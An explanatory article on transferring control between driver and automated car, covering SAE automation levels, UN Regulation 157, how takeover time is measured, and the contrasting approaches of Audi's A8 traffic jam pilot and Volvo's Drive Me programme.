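# Handing control between driver and automated car: the approaches of Audi and Volvo, and why safe transfer is difficult

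## Who is driving, and what happens in a handover

Some cars can steer, brake and accelerate by themselves on certain roads and in certain conditions, but a person has to drive the rest of the journey. A handover is the transfer of control between car and driver, in either direction. Giving control to the car takes little more than pressing a button. Taking it back is harder, because the driver may have spent the last twenty minutes reading messages and the car is still moving when it prompts them to drive. The driver's part in taking back control, from noticing the prompt to steering and braking again, is called takeover.

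Carmakers disagree about how much safety should depend on the handover. Audi held that the driver may look away from the road if the car calls them back in time. Volvo Cars held that a self-driving car must be safe without relying on the driver. A third position is that the driver must watch the road at all times, however much of the driving the car does.

### Who notices trouble, and who deals with it

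The usual vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which the engineering association SAE International wrote jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Engineers mostly call it J3016. It sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (the car can drive everywhere). The debate over handovers concerns Levels 2, 3 and 4, which differ in who must notice when something goes wrong and who must deal with it.

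| Level | Who must notice trouble | Who must deal with it |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2, supervised automation | The driver | The driver |
| Level 3, conditional or "eyes-off" automation | The car, which then calls the driver | The driver |
| Level 4 | The car | The car |

SAE International's own flow chart sorts features into levels in much the same way. A feature that both steers and controls speed, but needs the driver's supervision while it works normally, is Level 2. A feature that does not need supervision while it works normally, but relies on the driver to step in when it stops working normally, is Level 3.

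At Level 2, the person in the seat is the driver, with some help from the car. At Level 3, the car does all the driving under set conditions and the person may look away, but must remain what J3016 calls a fallback-ready user. According to FAME's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), an entry in a European online glossary of automated driving, this person must be qualified and able to drive, and must respond both to the car's requests and to any evident failure of the car that affects its driving. The second duty is hard to reconcile with being allowed to look away, because someone absorbed in a film is still supposed to notice a visible or audible failure even if the car makes no request. Levels 4 and 5 do not require such a person.

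Driving and coping with failure are separate abilities, as FAME's *Dynamic driving task fallback* (2024) explains, and a system can have the first without the second. A Level 3 system may handle every ordinary situation on its stretch of motorway well enough for the driver to read, but still have no dependable way to bring the car to safety if a sensor fails. It therefore signals the driver to take over.

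People often misunderstand two things about the levels. A level applies to the feature in use, not to the car, so one car may run at Level 3 in a queue, Level 2 on the open motorway and Level 0 in town on the same trip. A level also describes the role the designers expect the person to play, whatever the person actually does. According to SAE International, someone who uses adaptive cruise control and ignores the road is negligent but is still the driver.

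*Levels of Automation*, by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade association of carmakers, gives traffic jam assist as its example of Level 2. The car keeps its distance and its lane in a motorway queue, and the driver must monitor the road throughout. A Level 3 system can do the same job in the same queue. The two cars would look the same from the next lane, but a driver reading a newspaper would be using the Level 3 system as intended and misusing the Level 2 system.

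J3016 defines the levels but is explicitly not intended to impose requirements, so a car's level does not certify anything. *Defining Safe Level 2 & Level 3 Vehicles*, a 2021 post on the Safe Autonomy blog, argues that, as a result, a Level 2 or Level 3 car that does only the minimum to fit its definition is unlikely to be safe, and that this matters most at those two levels.

### The operational design domain

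Every system below Level 5 is designed to work only within certain limits of road, speed, weather and traffic, called its operational design domain. CEDR's *Impact of CAD on Safe Smart Roads* (2022), a presentation for a research programme of Europe's road authorities, rates the domain as at least as important as the level of automation, and notes that each developer defines its own to suit its technology. Two Level 3 cars may therefore prompt their drivers to take over at quite different places on the same road.

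The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the requirements for approving "automated lane keeping systems" in countries that apply it. These systems allow the driver to do something else while the car follows its lane. The first version took effect in January 2021, and the United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties to the regulation. The system may run only on roads that bar pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic, which in practice means motorways and similar roads. The original text capped the speed at 60 km/h, so the system was useful mainly in traffic jams. The current text allows speeds up to 130 km/h, but a car may use the system above 60 km/h only if it can also change lanes while bringing itself to a stop.

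Other conditions can change during a drive. The driver must be in the seat, belted and available to take over. The car must have detected no faults in its systems, its data recorder must be working, and the weather and road must be suitable. If any of these conditions lapses, the car must prompt the driver to take over.

Automated driving systems often meet conditions outside their domain. *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, by Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, lists poor weather, roadworks, tunnels, merges and darkness among these conditions. To find out how experienced people handle such moments, the study put eight Dutch driving assessors at a dummy wheel in real traffic jams, using what looked like an automated system while a concealed human drove. The experimenters issued an urgent takeover request when the gap to the vehicle in front grew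 beyond five seconds. A gap of that size means that the jam is clearing and the system, which is designed only for jams, must hand the car back to the driver just as the traffic speeds up.

### One handover, step by step

Suppose a driver is reading on a phone in a motorway queue while a Level 3 system drives. The takeover request described below follows the United Nations regulation.

1. The system nears its limit. The queue is thinning out, or the car has detected roadworks ahead.
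2. The car gives a takeover request: a light, together with a sound, a vibration or both. If the driver was watching a film on the car's own screen, the screen must cut it off. A phone plays on, since the rule covers only displays built into the car. Meanwhile the system goes on driving. Takeover time and time budget both start at this instant.
3. The driver looks up, and the eyes settle on the road.
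4. The driver puts the phone down, or drops it.
5. Hands return to the wheel and a foot to the pedals. By the fourth second after the request began, the car must have stepped up the warning and, if it is moving, added a vibration.
6. The driver reads the traffic: what is ahead, what the mirrors show, whether the next lane is free.
7. The driver switches the system off, with a button that guards against accidental presses, or by steering, braking or accelerating with a hand on the wheel. During a request it is also enough to take hold of the wheel, if the car can confirm that the driver is attentive, for instance from the direction of the driver's gaze.
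8. The driver deliberately steers or brakes. Takeover time ends here.
9. The driver completes the manoeuvre, perhaps a change of lane, and settles the car.

The time budget ends at the point by which the driver must be in control, such as the first cone of the roadworks, a stationary lorry or the edge of the system's domain. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, gives the usual calculation, which is the time the car would need to reach that point if it kept its present speed and lane. If all goes well, step 9 is over before the time budget ends.

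Real takeovers are less orderly than the list. A driver may seize the wheel before seeing anything, and one who brakes with a hand on the wheel performs steps 7 and 8 in a single movement. *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, by Cao, Zhou and colleagues, instead divides a takeover into three broad stages. In orientation, the driver notices the request and turns to the road without yet fully grasping the situation. Initialisation starts once the driver has enough information and has decided what to do, and it leads up to the first deliberate move. Execution lasts until the manoeuvre is complete.

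An invented example shows how the two clocks relate. A car travels at 60 km/h, which is 16.7 metres per second, and gives its request 10 seconds before a closed lane. The closure is 167 metres away. If the driver first steers after 4 seconds, the car has used up 67 metres, and the driver has 6 seconds and 100 metres in which to change lanes. In general:

time left for the manoeuvre = time budget − takeover time

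A designer has to set the time budget in advance, without knowing how long a particular driver will take. The designer therefore estimates the takeover time and adds a margin for the manoeuvre and for errors in the estimate. Liang and colleagues call this margin the takeover buffer, and write the time budget as takeover time plus buffer. The 6 seconds in the example were the time left over after the takeover, whereas the designer chooses the buffer beforehand.

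### Where the clock stops

Researchers do not all stop measuring at step 8, which accounts for some of the disagreement among published takeover times. ISO 21959:2020 defines takeover time as the interval from the start of the takeover request to the start of manual driving, but Liang and colleagues report that researchers interpret the start of manual driving in two ways. Some take it to be the first visible sign that the driver is physically ready, such as putting their hands back on the wheel or pressing the button for manual driving. Others take it to be the driver's first conscious control input, which they usually identify by a steering-wheel angle of more than 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed by more than 10 per cent.

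Takeover time ends at step 5 or step 7 of the list above on the first reading, and at step 8 on the second. A study that stops at "hands on wheel" will usually report a shorter time for the same takeover, since it leaves out most of the period in which the driver works out what to do. It will also tend to find that circumstances matter less. Liang and colleagues cite two experiments in which the time drivers took to become physically ready hardly changed from one traffic situation to another, perhaps because drivers put their hands back by reflex. Most of the difference between an easy takeover and a hard one arises after that, so they adopt the second reading, which is better for measuring how long drivers need.

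Cao and colleagues reviewed 71 experiments on takeovers from Level 3 automation. Of these, 14 timed the return of hand or foot, 30 timed the switching-off of the system, 25 timed the first manoeuvre, and only three timed a lane change through to its end. Even among studies that waited for a deliberate input, the threshold varied widely. For steering it was a quarter of a degree in one study and 10 degrees in another, and for the brake it ranged from 0.036 to 10 per cent of pedal travel. A hand landing on the wheel might well turn it a quarter of a degree, in which case the study has in effect timed step 5. Terms also varied, with "reaction time" meaning the interval to the first manoeuvre in one paper and to hands on the wheel in another. A figure for takeover time is close to meaningless without knowing when the timing stopped.

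### Planned and urgent handovers

The United Nations regulation divides the events that require a handover into planned and unplanned. Planned events are known in advance, such as reaching a motorway exit on the car's route. Unplanned events cannot be known when the journey starts but are very likely to happen sooner or later. Examples are roadworks, bad weather, an approaching ambulance, missing lane markings or a load falling from a lorry.

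Under the regulation, the car must ask the driver to take over as soon as it detects an unplanned event. For a planned event, it must ask early enough that it can stop before reaching the event if the driver never responds. It does this by a minimal risk manoeuvre, usually a controlled stop, which may not begin until at least 10 seconds after the request unless the car has a severe failure. At 60 km/h, a car covers 167 metres in those 10 seconds and needs about another 35 to stop at 4 metres per second squared, the maximum deceleration the regulation allows in normal cases. The request must therefore come about 200 metres before the exit. At 130 km/h, it must come more than half a kilometre before.

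An unplanned handover is not always urgent. Fog two kilometres ahead may require one but leaves the driver plenty of time, while a planned handover becomes urgent if the driver ignores the request. Bazilinskyy and colleagues included this escalation in their trial. As the car approached a tunnel, the assessors saw an orange screen, then a red one if they did not take over. Liang and colleagues use a scale from an earlier review, in which a situation is highly urgent when a collision is 8 seconds away or less, moderately urgent between 8 and 15 seconds, and of low urgency beyond that or when no collision is expected.

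Many of the best-known experiments test urgent handovers, in which the driver has 5 or 7 seconds to respond to an obstacle in the lane. Under the UN regulation, drivers are not meant to face that situation. An approved system must be able to stop by itself for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane at any speed at which it operates, and must brake or swerve by itself when a collision is imminent. If the driver is slow to take over, the car should therefore stop on the motorway, which is also dangerous, rather than hit the obstacle. The experiments are closer to cases where the car's sensors or software have already failed.

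## Audi's position: the driver may look away if the car gives notice

On 11 July 2017 Audi presented a new version of the A8, its largest saloon, in Barcelona. Audi had designed the car to drive itself in motorway jams while the driver did something else, and Audi (2017) announced that this function, the AI traffic jam pilot, would go into production gradually from 2018. No carmaker had yet sold a Level 3 system, and Audi never sold this one. But the system relied on the handover, and Audi described it in enough detail for outsiders to see how the company meant to make the handover work.

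### Time regained, within narrow limits

Peter Bergmiller, the leader of Audi's project, wanted customers to make better use of the time they spend in traffic jams, which he calls "lost time" in Volkswagen Group's *Tomorrow autonomous driving, today the Traffic Jam Pilot*. Peter Mertens, who ran technical development on Audi's board, told Digital Trends in 2017 that the value of an autonomous car lies in "what you can do while it drives itself". In a German press text, Audi (2017) estimated that drivers freed from steering would gain about an hour a day on average. That estimate is for a future in which cars drive themselves nearly everywhere. The traffic jam pilot would have freed drivers only in slow motorway traffic, which for many drivers is a small part of that hour.

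Audi also expected a gain in safety. Its *On autopilot into the future* (2017) attributes up to 90 per cent of road accidents to driver error. Audi's French-language press kit, *TechDay conduite assistée*, includes an interview about traffic jams with Michael Schreckenberg, a traffic researcher at the University of Duisburg-Essen. He explains that drivers who follow too closely and brake too hard set off waves of stopping traffic, which he expects automated systems to reduce. He also says that a jam becomes really dangerous just after a driver gets out of such a wave, because many people feel released, lose concentration and rush into the next one. The traffic jam pilot would return control to the driver at about that moment.

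Audi restricted the system to conditions that change slowly. The driver could switch it on only when the car was on a motorway or similar multi-lane road with a physical barrier between the two directions, slow nose-to-tail traffic filled every lane, the car was travelling at no more than 60 km/h, and the sensors detected no traffic lights or pedestrians. Digital maps helped enforce these limits. SlashGear's *2019 Audi A8 Level 3 Autonomy First-Drive* describes a test drive near Düsseldorf in which the system announced that it was switching off as the car came to a rural area with traffic lights.

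Restricting the system to traffic jams matters because cars move slowly in them. Schreckenberg puts the average speed in a jam at 10 km/h. At that speed a car covers 28 metres in 10 seconds, and braking at 4 metres per second squared stops it in about one metre. At 130 km/h the two distances add up to more than half a kilometre. In a real jam, it therefore matters little if a driver is slow to look up from a film, and the car can stop almost at once if the driver never looks up.

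Audi still regarded this as a large step. Mertens told Digital Trends that the gap between Levels 2 and 3 is bigger than the gap between Levels 3 and 5. A system that lets the driver look away must recognise several seconds in advance that it will soon face conditions it cannot handle.

### Switching on, and looking away

When the four conditions were met, a button marked AI on the centre console lit up white, and a message appeared on the digital instrument display between two pulsing white bands. Once the driver pressed the button, the lights turned green, the display showed a stylised A8 from behind, and the driver could take their feet off the pedals and their hands off the wheel. According to Digital Trends, touching the wheel again after pressing the button turned the system off, because the car treated the touch as a sign that the driver wanted to drive.

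After a takeover, the system stayed on standby until the driver switched it off with the button. When the conditions returned, the display showed that the system was available, and the driver only had to let go of the wheel to restart it. This is convenient in stop-and-go traffic, but letting go of the wheel starts the automation only when the system is available. A driver who misread the display could suffer mode confusion, the mistaken belief that a system is driving when it isn't. The press kit does not discuss this risk.

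Audi permitted less than the definition of Level 3 allows. Drivers could do what the car's own screens and controls supported, as far as national law allowed. In Germany that meant watching television or a DVD on the 10.1-inch central screen, answering e-mails, writing messages, making appointments or reading the news. Drivers generally could not read a newspaper, because it would hide their face from the camera and the car would then request a takeover. Some of the journalists who tried the car missed this restriction. TechRadar's *Look, no hands!* and Taylor's (2017) *Audi's autonomous driving future* both list reading a book among the things a driver may do.

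The restriction helped the handover in two ways. It kept the driver's face in view, and it kept the driver's attention on something the car could take away, unlike a paperback. When the car requested a takeover, it removed the picture from the central screen and lowered the sound.

The camera sat above the dashboard and tracked the position and movement of the driver's head and eyes. If the eyes stayed shut for a long time, which the press kit does not define, the car prompted the driver to prepare to take over. Audi stressed that the software worked on anonymous measurements inside the car and did not store the images or send them anywhere.

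Audi called this driver readiness detection, which overstates what the camera could do. A camera of this kind can detect that somebody is awake and facing roughly forwards, but it cannot easily determine whether a person in the middle of a difficult e-mail will understand the traffic a few seconds after looking up. Audi offered no evidence that its measurements predicted this.

### The takeover request

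A takeover request could be triggered if traffic thinned out or sped up, if the car reached the end of the suitable road, or if the driver dozed off or was hidden from the camera. Using the indicator also triggered one, because Audi had not designed the system to change lanes and took the signal to mean that the driver wanted to. The warning then escalated through three phases, which Audi describes in the press kit.

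| Phase | What the driver sees | What the driver hears | What the driver feels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Request | Red light pulses at the edges of the instrument display; the AI symbol and button turn red | A soft warning tone | Nothing yet |
| 2. "Acute" warning | A message to resume full control | A clearer tone; the audio system goes quieter | The car slows gently, then with a jolt; the seat belt tightens lightly three times |
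| 3. Emergency intervention | The hazard lights come on | A piercing tone | The belt tightens fully and the car brakes to a halt in its lane |

Once the car had stopped, it applied the parking brake, moved the transmission to park, unlocked the doors and switched on the interior lights. If the driver still did nothing, it placed an emergency call.

Journalists who deliberately ignored the warnings describe broadly the same sequence but disagree on whether the belt or the brakes came first. Taylor felt the belt tighten and saw the hazard lights come on before any hard braking. The Digital Trends reporter felt a jab of the brakes and then the belt, and found the experience terrifying. Either the prototypes still varied or the shaking made the order hard to remember.

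Audi's documents give the driver about 10 seconds to take back control, though the wording varies. The September 2017 press text requires the driver to be able to do so "within 10 seconds" of the request, but its definition of Level 3 mentions only "several seconds" of warning. The press kit gives a figure of about 10 seconds, depending on the situation, and the German text of July 2017 requires only that the driver be able to take over when asked. None of these texts guarantees a minimum. The press kit also doesn't specify how the 10 seconds are divided among the phases, or whether they end when the car starts to slow or when it starts its emergency stop.

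Taylor reports that Audi aimed for the same 10 seconds on prototypes that drove faster than the A8's system would, which suggests that Audi thought a person needs that long at any speed. The car must then sense the road far enough ahead to give that much notice. SlashGear gives the range of the A8's laser scanner as 80 metres, which the car covers in 4.8 seconds at 60 km/h. The long-range radar reaches further, but Audi could not safely assume a 10-second warning of a stationary object and did not rely on one. If an obstacle appeared, the A8 would steer round it if there was room in its own lane, and otherwise brake to a stop. The 10 seconds were for gradual changes, such as a jam breaking up or a driver falling asleep.

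During those seconds the car had to keep driving, even if something had gone wrong. Audi therefore had it compute its picture of the surroundings twice, once in the central driver assistance controller and once in the control unit of the long-range radar. Audi developer Stefan Rietdorf told SlashGear that separate teams wrote the two versions of the software and could not share code, so a mistake in one was unlikely to appear in the other.

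The end of the takeover request was harder to design than it looks, because the car has to recognize when the driver has taken back control. "But how do you tell the car that?" asks Lautenschlager, a colleague of Bergmiller's. Audi counted the driver as back in control when, for example, sensors in the rim detected that the driver had grasped the wheel. But a driver can grasp the wheel while still watching a film. The later United Nations regulation also requires a sign of attention. Audi had a camera that might have detected one, but the press kit mentions no such check at the moment of takeover.

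The last resort, stopping in lane, has a similar weakness. Audi argues that stopping in slow traffic makes sense because it prevents the A8 from rolling on out of control. That seems right in a dense jam, but one of the main reasons the car asked the driver to take over was that the jam was clearing. The A8 kept to a maximum of 60 km/h and drove on for a few seconds while the cars ahead pulled away. If the driver never responded, it would stop in a lane where the other cars were accelerating. Audi's September text gives the hard shoulder as its example of a safe position for Level 4, but the A8 could not get there because it could not change lanes.

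Audi promised to accept full liability for anything that went wrong while the system was driving. When SlashGear asked who would be responsible during the 10-second handover, Audi replied that this still needed to be defined. A recorder in the car was to help settle disputes over responsibility. It would log every transfer of control and every takeover request, and keep the entries for six months. After a collision, it would also store the driver's steering and braking, the state of the system, and the camera-based assessment of whether the driver had been ready.

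### What Audi tested, and what it published

Audi had been building self-driving prototypes for years. The July 2017 text lists a TTS sports car that drew the company's four rings on a Utah salt lake in 2009 and a driverless TT that climbed Pikes Peak in Colorado a year later. In January 2015 an A7 research car covered 900 kilometres of highway between Stanford and Las Vegas, and that May another automated Audi drove through heavy city traffic in Shanghai. Audi presents these runs as evidence of how well the cars drove, but reports nothing about how people took back control.

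Audi developed the traffic jam pilot through computer simulation and extensive driving on German motorways in search of congestion. Bergmiller wanted to see how other drivers behave, since habits such as moving aside for an ambulance are hard to teach to software. Taylor, who rode along in heavy traffic, admired how smoothly the car drove and how it kept to one side of its lane to leave room for emergency vehicles. He also reports that the system dropped out frequently, partly because it could not handle a complicated road layout.

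Audi's developers considered the dropouts a strength, because they believed the system should always return control when there is doubt. Each dropout is also a handover, so a cautious system with a narrow operating domain makes handovers easier but more frequent.

Audi's press kit reports that most of the company's test users responded to the first request. This is the only information it gives on whether ordinary drivers took over in time. Audi does not give the number of users, the percentage who responded, how long they took, what they were doing when the request came, or how many needed the jolts and the belt.

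Outsiders could judge the system only from short demonstrations. Registered test drivers alone could use it in public traffic, so Digital Trends tried it on a private airfield, where the A8 followed a slow Audi Q7 that stood in for a traffic jam. An Audi engineer triggered the takeover request while the reporter tried to keep looking at the television. This took real effort at first but grew easier with each attempt. SlashGear's reporter, after a similar trial, judged 10 seconds more than enough time to take over.

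These reporters knew that a warning was coming and were in no danger from the traffic. Their trials show that the alarm is very hard to miss, but they reveal much less about whether someone who has spent half an hour on e-mail can then judge a gap in the next lane. The reporters also had a rehearsal, which Digital Trends said helped a lot in trusting the system. Digital Trends asked whether future owners would get the same demonstration and was told that this might depend on the dealer and the location.

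Audi did sponsor research on people in self-driving cars, but with a different aim. In its "25th Hour" project, named for the hour a day that automation might free, Audi and the Fraunhofer Institute for Industrial Engineering in Germany studied how digital signals, lighting and sound in the cabin affect stress and concentration, so that designers could turn a future car into, for instance, a perfect workplace. This goal may even have conflicted with the needs of the traffic jam pilot, since a driver concentrating deeply on something else is harder to bring back to driving. The universities that Audi mentions in the same text were partners in machine learning.

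The press kit includes no takeover times, error counts or driving-simulator studies, and cites no paper containing them. Anyone who wanted to check the 10-second figure had to use other people's experiments.

### Why the function never reached customers

Audi said from the start that the law would decide when and where drivers could use the system. In its press kit, Audi distinguishes approval rules, which set the technical requirements a car must meet before a company may sell it in a country, from traffic rules, which set what the person at the wheel may do. Germany had changed its traffic rules in June 2017 to allow this sort of driving, and Audi hoped other countries would follow within months.

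The difference between the two kinds of law confused even people who rode in the car. TechRadar called its trip through a Düsseldorf traffic jam perfectly legal, while Digital Trends reported that the public could not yet use the function. Both had a point, since German law now let a driver look away, but no country had yet approved a car for this use.

According to Taylor, the main obstacle in Europe was Regulation 79, an older United Nations rule that allowed hands-free steering only up to 10 km/h, enough for parking. Audi expected to get around it. Thorsten Leonhardt, its specialist in the law of automated driving, said the company would probably seek an exemption under European Union rules, as Mercedes-Benz had done for its lane-change assistant. Meanwhile, Audi sold the A8 in Europe without some of the hardware, including the camera that watched the driver, because it did not want customers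 to pay for equipment they could not use.

In April 2020, Audi gave up its plan to offer Level 3 automation in the A8. Hans-Joachim Rothenpieler, by then head of technical development, told Automotive News Europe (*Audi quits bid to give A8 Level 3 autonomy*, 2020) that there was no legal framework for Level 3 and that "it is not possible to homologate such functions anywhere in the world", meaning to get them approved for series production. The A8 was already well into its production life, with a facelift due the next year, and Audi thought too little time was left to make the system comply with rules that did not yet exist.

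The legal reason was genuine. Audi had already called the law the central question in 2017, and the regulators in Geneva had still not agreed on an approval procedure when Rothenpieler spoke. But his "not possible" is slightly too strong, because Audi had once planned to request an exemption. Neither his remarks nor Audi's later statement explains what became of that plan.

The law cannot explain why Audi sold no Level 3 system in the following six years. United Nations Regulation 157 took effect nine months after the announcement, and its first version covered almost the same driving conditions as the traffic jam pilot. Mercedes-Benz and BMW went on to sell Level 3 systems. If approval had been the only obstacle, Audi would probably have brought the function back in the facelifted A8 or a later model.

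Audi gave other reasons the following month in a statement to Autovista24, reported in *Audi A8 will not feature level 3 autonomy* (2020). It mentioned development costs, the share of buyers likely to order the function and the demand expected in each country. It also said automated driving had proved extremely complex and expensive. These reasons fit the later years better, because a system that works only in slow motorway jams, comes in an expensive saloon and is allowed in few countries has few buyers to cover its cost.

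Liability is the other likely explanation. Unnamed sources close to Audi told Automotive News Europe that the company's lawyers had warned against any Level 3 system, because nobody could guarantee that customers would service their cars properly. If a neglected car crashed while driving itself, Audi would be liable even for a system that had been 99.9 per cent safe on delivery. This evidence is second-hand and hard to reconcile with Audi's confident acceptance of liability in 2017, but it is consistent with what Audi did next. Rothenpieler said that the company would concentrate on Level 2 systems, which leave legal responsibility with the driver, and that "the euphoria in the auto industry around Level 3 has subsided substantially".

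Six years later, S&P Global (2026) gives much the same account of the whole industry. The manufacturer's liability holds Level 3 back, since carmakers can sell advanced Level 2 systems that customers like without taking it on. Law is also an obstacle in its account, because each country must write the expanded United Nations rules into national law before drivers can use the systems they permit. S&P Global names Croatia, the Czech Republic and Germany among the few that have done so, and finds Level 3 limited mainly to German roads.

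The best-supported explanation is that missing rules stopped Traffic Jam Pilot before 2020, and that cost, weak demand and liability kept Audi from reviving it once the rules arrived. Some observers blamed the handover itself. Electrek called the return of control to an inattentive driver the central challenge, whatever the state of the technology. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, says in J.D. Power's *Audi Traffic Jam Pilot Level 3 Driving Assistance Tech Delayed* that Level 3 makes it hard for people to tell from moment to moment whether they are driving or riding. They may be right about the difficulty, but there is no sign that it drove Audi's decision. Audi came closest to citing it when it told Autovista24 that findings from continuing tests, together with unsettled legal requirements, had made the introduction hard to plan, but it did not reveal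 the findings.

### Hands off, eyes on

Buyers of the A8 got only supervised automation. An Audi document filed with the American road safety regulator in 2018 lists an optional adaptive cruise assist, which combined cruise control, lane keeping and a traffic jam assistant. Audi went further with supervised automation in the summer of 2026. Carscoops' *Audi Gives Its Biggest SUV Level 2 Hands-Free Driving* describes a system for the new Q9 that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved stretches of motorway in the United States, Canada and Germany, at up to 85 mph or 130 km/h depending on the country.

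Much of the equipment in the Q9's system resembles that of the A8's old traffic jam pilot. A camera, now on the steering column, follows the driver's eyes and head. If the driver does not respond, the warnings escalate and the car eventually makes a controlled stop. In the A8 the camera checked that a driver who was free to watch television had not fallen asleep, whereas in the Q9 it checks that the driver is paying attention to the driving. Audi says that the driver "remains responsible and must stay alert at all times". Because the driver is watching, Audi can offer the system at more than twice the speed of the traffic jam pilot, and a tap on the indicator, which would have ended automated driving in the A8, makes the Q9 change lanes.

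Work on Level 3 continues elsewhere in the Volkswagen Group, Audi's parent. Autovista24 reported in 2020 that the work would pass to a new software division of the group, with former Audi managers in charge of automated driving. According to Carscoops' *Volkswagen’s Level 3 Debuts On Two Cars The West Will Never See*, from July 2026, Volkswagen now intends to put Level 3 in customers' cars in China in the second half of 2027. It plans to use technology from Horizon Robotics, a Chinese company with which it runs a joint venture called Carizon.

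The headline overstates what the two cars, the ID. Unyx 06 and 07, can do today. They have a Level 2 system that follows a navigation route on motorways and can park from memory. A more capable Level 2 version, which also works in cities, is due in seven Volkswagen models in China before the end of 2026. Nine years after Barcelona, the group has a date for Level 3, but no customer can use it yet.

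## Volvo's position: the car should not depend on the driver

In February 2015, more than two years before Audi showed its A8, Volvo Cars published the design of a self-driving car for ordinary commuters. Its engineers assumed that nobody could expect a driver to be ready "to suddenly intervene in a critical situation". The car therefore had to handle difficult traffic and its own faults, and stop somewhere safe if the driver never responded. Eight months later, Volvo's chief executive said that the manufacturer should be liable for whatever the car did while driving itself.

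Volvo Cars, the carmaker, has been separate from the truck maker Volvo Group since Ford bought it in 1999. The Chinese company Geely took it over in 2010. The shared name still causes confusion. Auto Express' *Volvo's ‘Drive Me’ self-driving car programme delayed*, an article about the carmaker's trials, ends with a self-driving mining truck from the Volvo Group.

Volvo offered drivers the same benefit as Audi did. Peter Mertens, who presented the 2015 design as Volvo's head of research and development, said it would turn commuting "from lost time to quality time". He later moved to Audi, where by 2017 he was promoting the A8's traffic jam pilot.

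### Why a good system makes a poor supervisor

The reasoning behind Volvo's assumption is older than self-driving cars. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that engineers automate industrial plants partly because they consider human operators unreliable, yet they leave those operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Operators are usually left to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

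People are bad at both monitoring automation and taking over from it. Even a motivated person cannot keep watching for more than about half an hour when hardly anything happens. Taking over is hard because skills fade without practice, and because someone called in suddenly has to find out what state the process is in. Bainbridge mentions plant operators who came to the control room a quarter or half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. Automation also tends to hand over control when something has gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual after having had little practice.

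Better automation makes this worse. Suppose a driver commutes for an hour a day, 250 days a year. If the system needs help once in 10 hours, the driver has to step in every two weeks, which is often enough to keep most people wary. If it needs help once in 1,000 hours, the driver has to step in every four years. The second system is a hundred times more reliable, but its driver has probably stopped expecting trouble and has almost no practice at dealing with it.

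Bainbridge's argument is weaker for cars than for chemical plants. The driver of a partly automated car still drives the rest of the route by hand, so basic driving skills are less likely to fade. A camera can check whether the driver is watching the road. Many handovers are also routine, such as when a car reaches its motorway exit. The argument applies best to sudden failures, where Volvo's engineers ruled out help from the driver.

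Kahl, in *Safety and quality of life*, summarises Volvo's view as being that nobody wants an autopilot they have to supervise. When Volvo unveiled its electric EX90, it still saw no need for hands-free Level 2 systems such as General Motors' Super Cruise, according to Ulrich (2023) in *Volvo's New Sensor Sweet*. The company wanted driving to be either supervised or unsupervised, and regarded anything in between as potentially unsafe, at least for the time being.

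### A car with its own backups

Volvo's plan for unsupervised driving dates from 2013, when it launched a project called Drive Me with the press release *Volvo Car Group initiates world unique Swedish pilot project with self-driving cars*. Volvo planned to give 100 self-driving cars to customers in Gothenburg, its home city, for use on about 50 kilometres of selected roads. These were ordinary commuter routes, with stretches of motorway and frequent queues. The city and the two national transport authorities were partners, and Volvo expected the first cars on the road by 2017.

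Erik Coelingh, a technical specialist at Volvo, said in a release that the car should handle every traffic situation by itself, including leaving the traffic and finding a safe "harbour" if for any reason the driver could not take back control. However, the driver was still expected to be available for occasional control after a "sufficiently comfortable transition time". The release classed the cars as highly automated under a scheme from Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, a category that roughly matches Level 3.

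These statements are compatible if the driver's availability is only a convenience, since most commuters would rather take over at their exit than have the car park itself in a lay-by. But if the car could not always reach a safe place to stop, the driver was still a backup, and Volvo's position was closer to Audi's than it sounded. In 2013 Volvo did not define a comfortable transition time or explain how available a driver had to be.

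The 2015 design resolves most of this tension. Volvo analysed the technical faults that might occur and gave the car a fail-operational architecture, which keeps working after one of its parts fails. If the brakes of an ordinary car lose power, for example, the driver is the backup and can press the pedal harder. Volvo thought someone reading or resting was unlikely to be prepared to press the pedal at all, so the self-driving car needed a second, independent braking system. Coelingh compared the approach to that of the aircraft industry and said that 99 per cent reliability was "not good enough".

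The sensors overlapped for similar reasons. Several radars and cameras, along with a laser scanner, covered the road ahead and the car's surroundings, and more than one computer processed their data. The car determined its position by matching this data to a detailed three-dimensional map. It would drive itself only in suitable conditions, for example on roads without oncoming traffic, cyclists or pedestrians.

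Drivers would still have to take over at the end of the route, in exceptional weather or after a technical fault. The transport authorities' control centre sent the car traffic data, and its operators could also tell drivers to switch off automated driving. In every case the car would find a safe place to stop if the driver did not take over in time.

### Two paddles and a one-minute countdown

Volvo showed the controls for the handover in the autumn of 2015 under the name IntelliSafe Auto Pilot. CarAdvice's *Volvo IntelliSafe Auto Pilot driverless technology previewed* describes two paddles on the steering wheel and a 60-second countdown. Volvo Cars confirms both details in its own release, which sets out the following sequence:

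1. The car enters a stretch of road where it can drive itself. It displays a message, and lights on the paddles flash.
2. The driver pulls both paddles at the same time.
3. The lights turn a constant green, and the car confirms that it has taken over both the driving and the supervision.
4. When automated driving is about to end, the car prompts the driver to take over and displays a countdown of 60 seconds.
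5. The driver uses the paddles to take back control. If the driver has not done so within the minute, the car brings itself to a safe stop.

A minute is about six times the notice Audi planned to give. At 100 km/h a car travels 1.7 kilometres in that time, but the laser scanner in Volvo's design could detect vehicles only up to 150 metres away, or 5.4 seconds ahead. The car could therefore give a minute's notice only of events known from the map or the control centre, or of gradual changes such as worsening weather. It had to deal with a fallen load or a stationary lorry itself, and after a fault it had to keep driving safely on its backups for up to a minute. Volvo could plan such a long countdown only because the car was meant to manage without the driver for that long.

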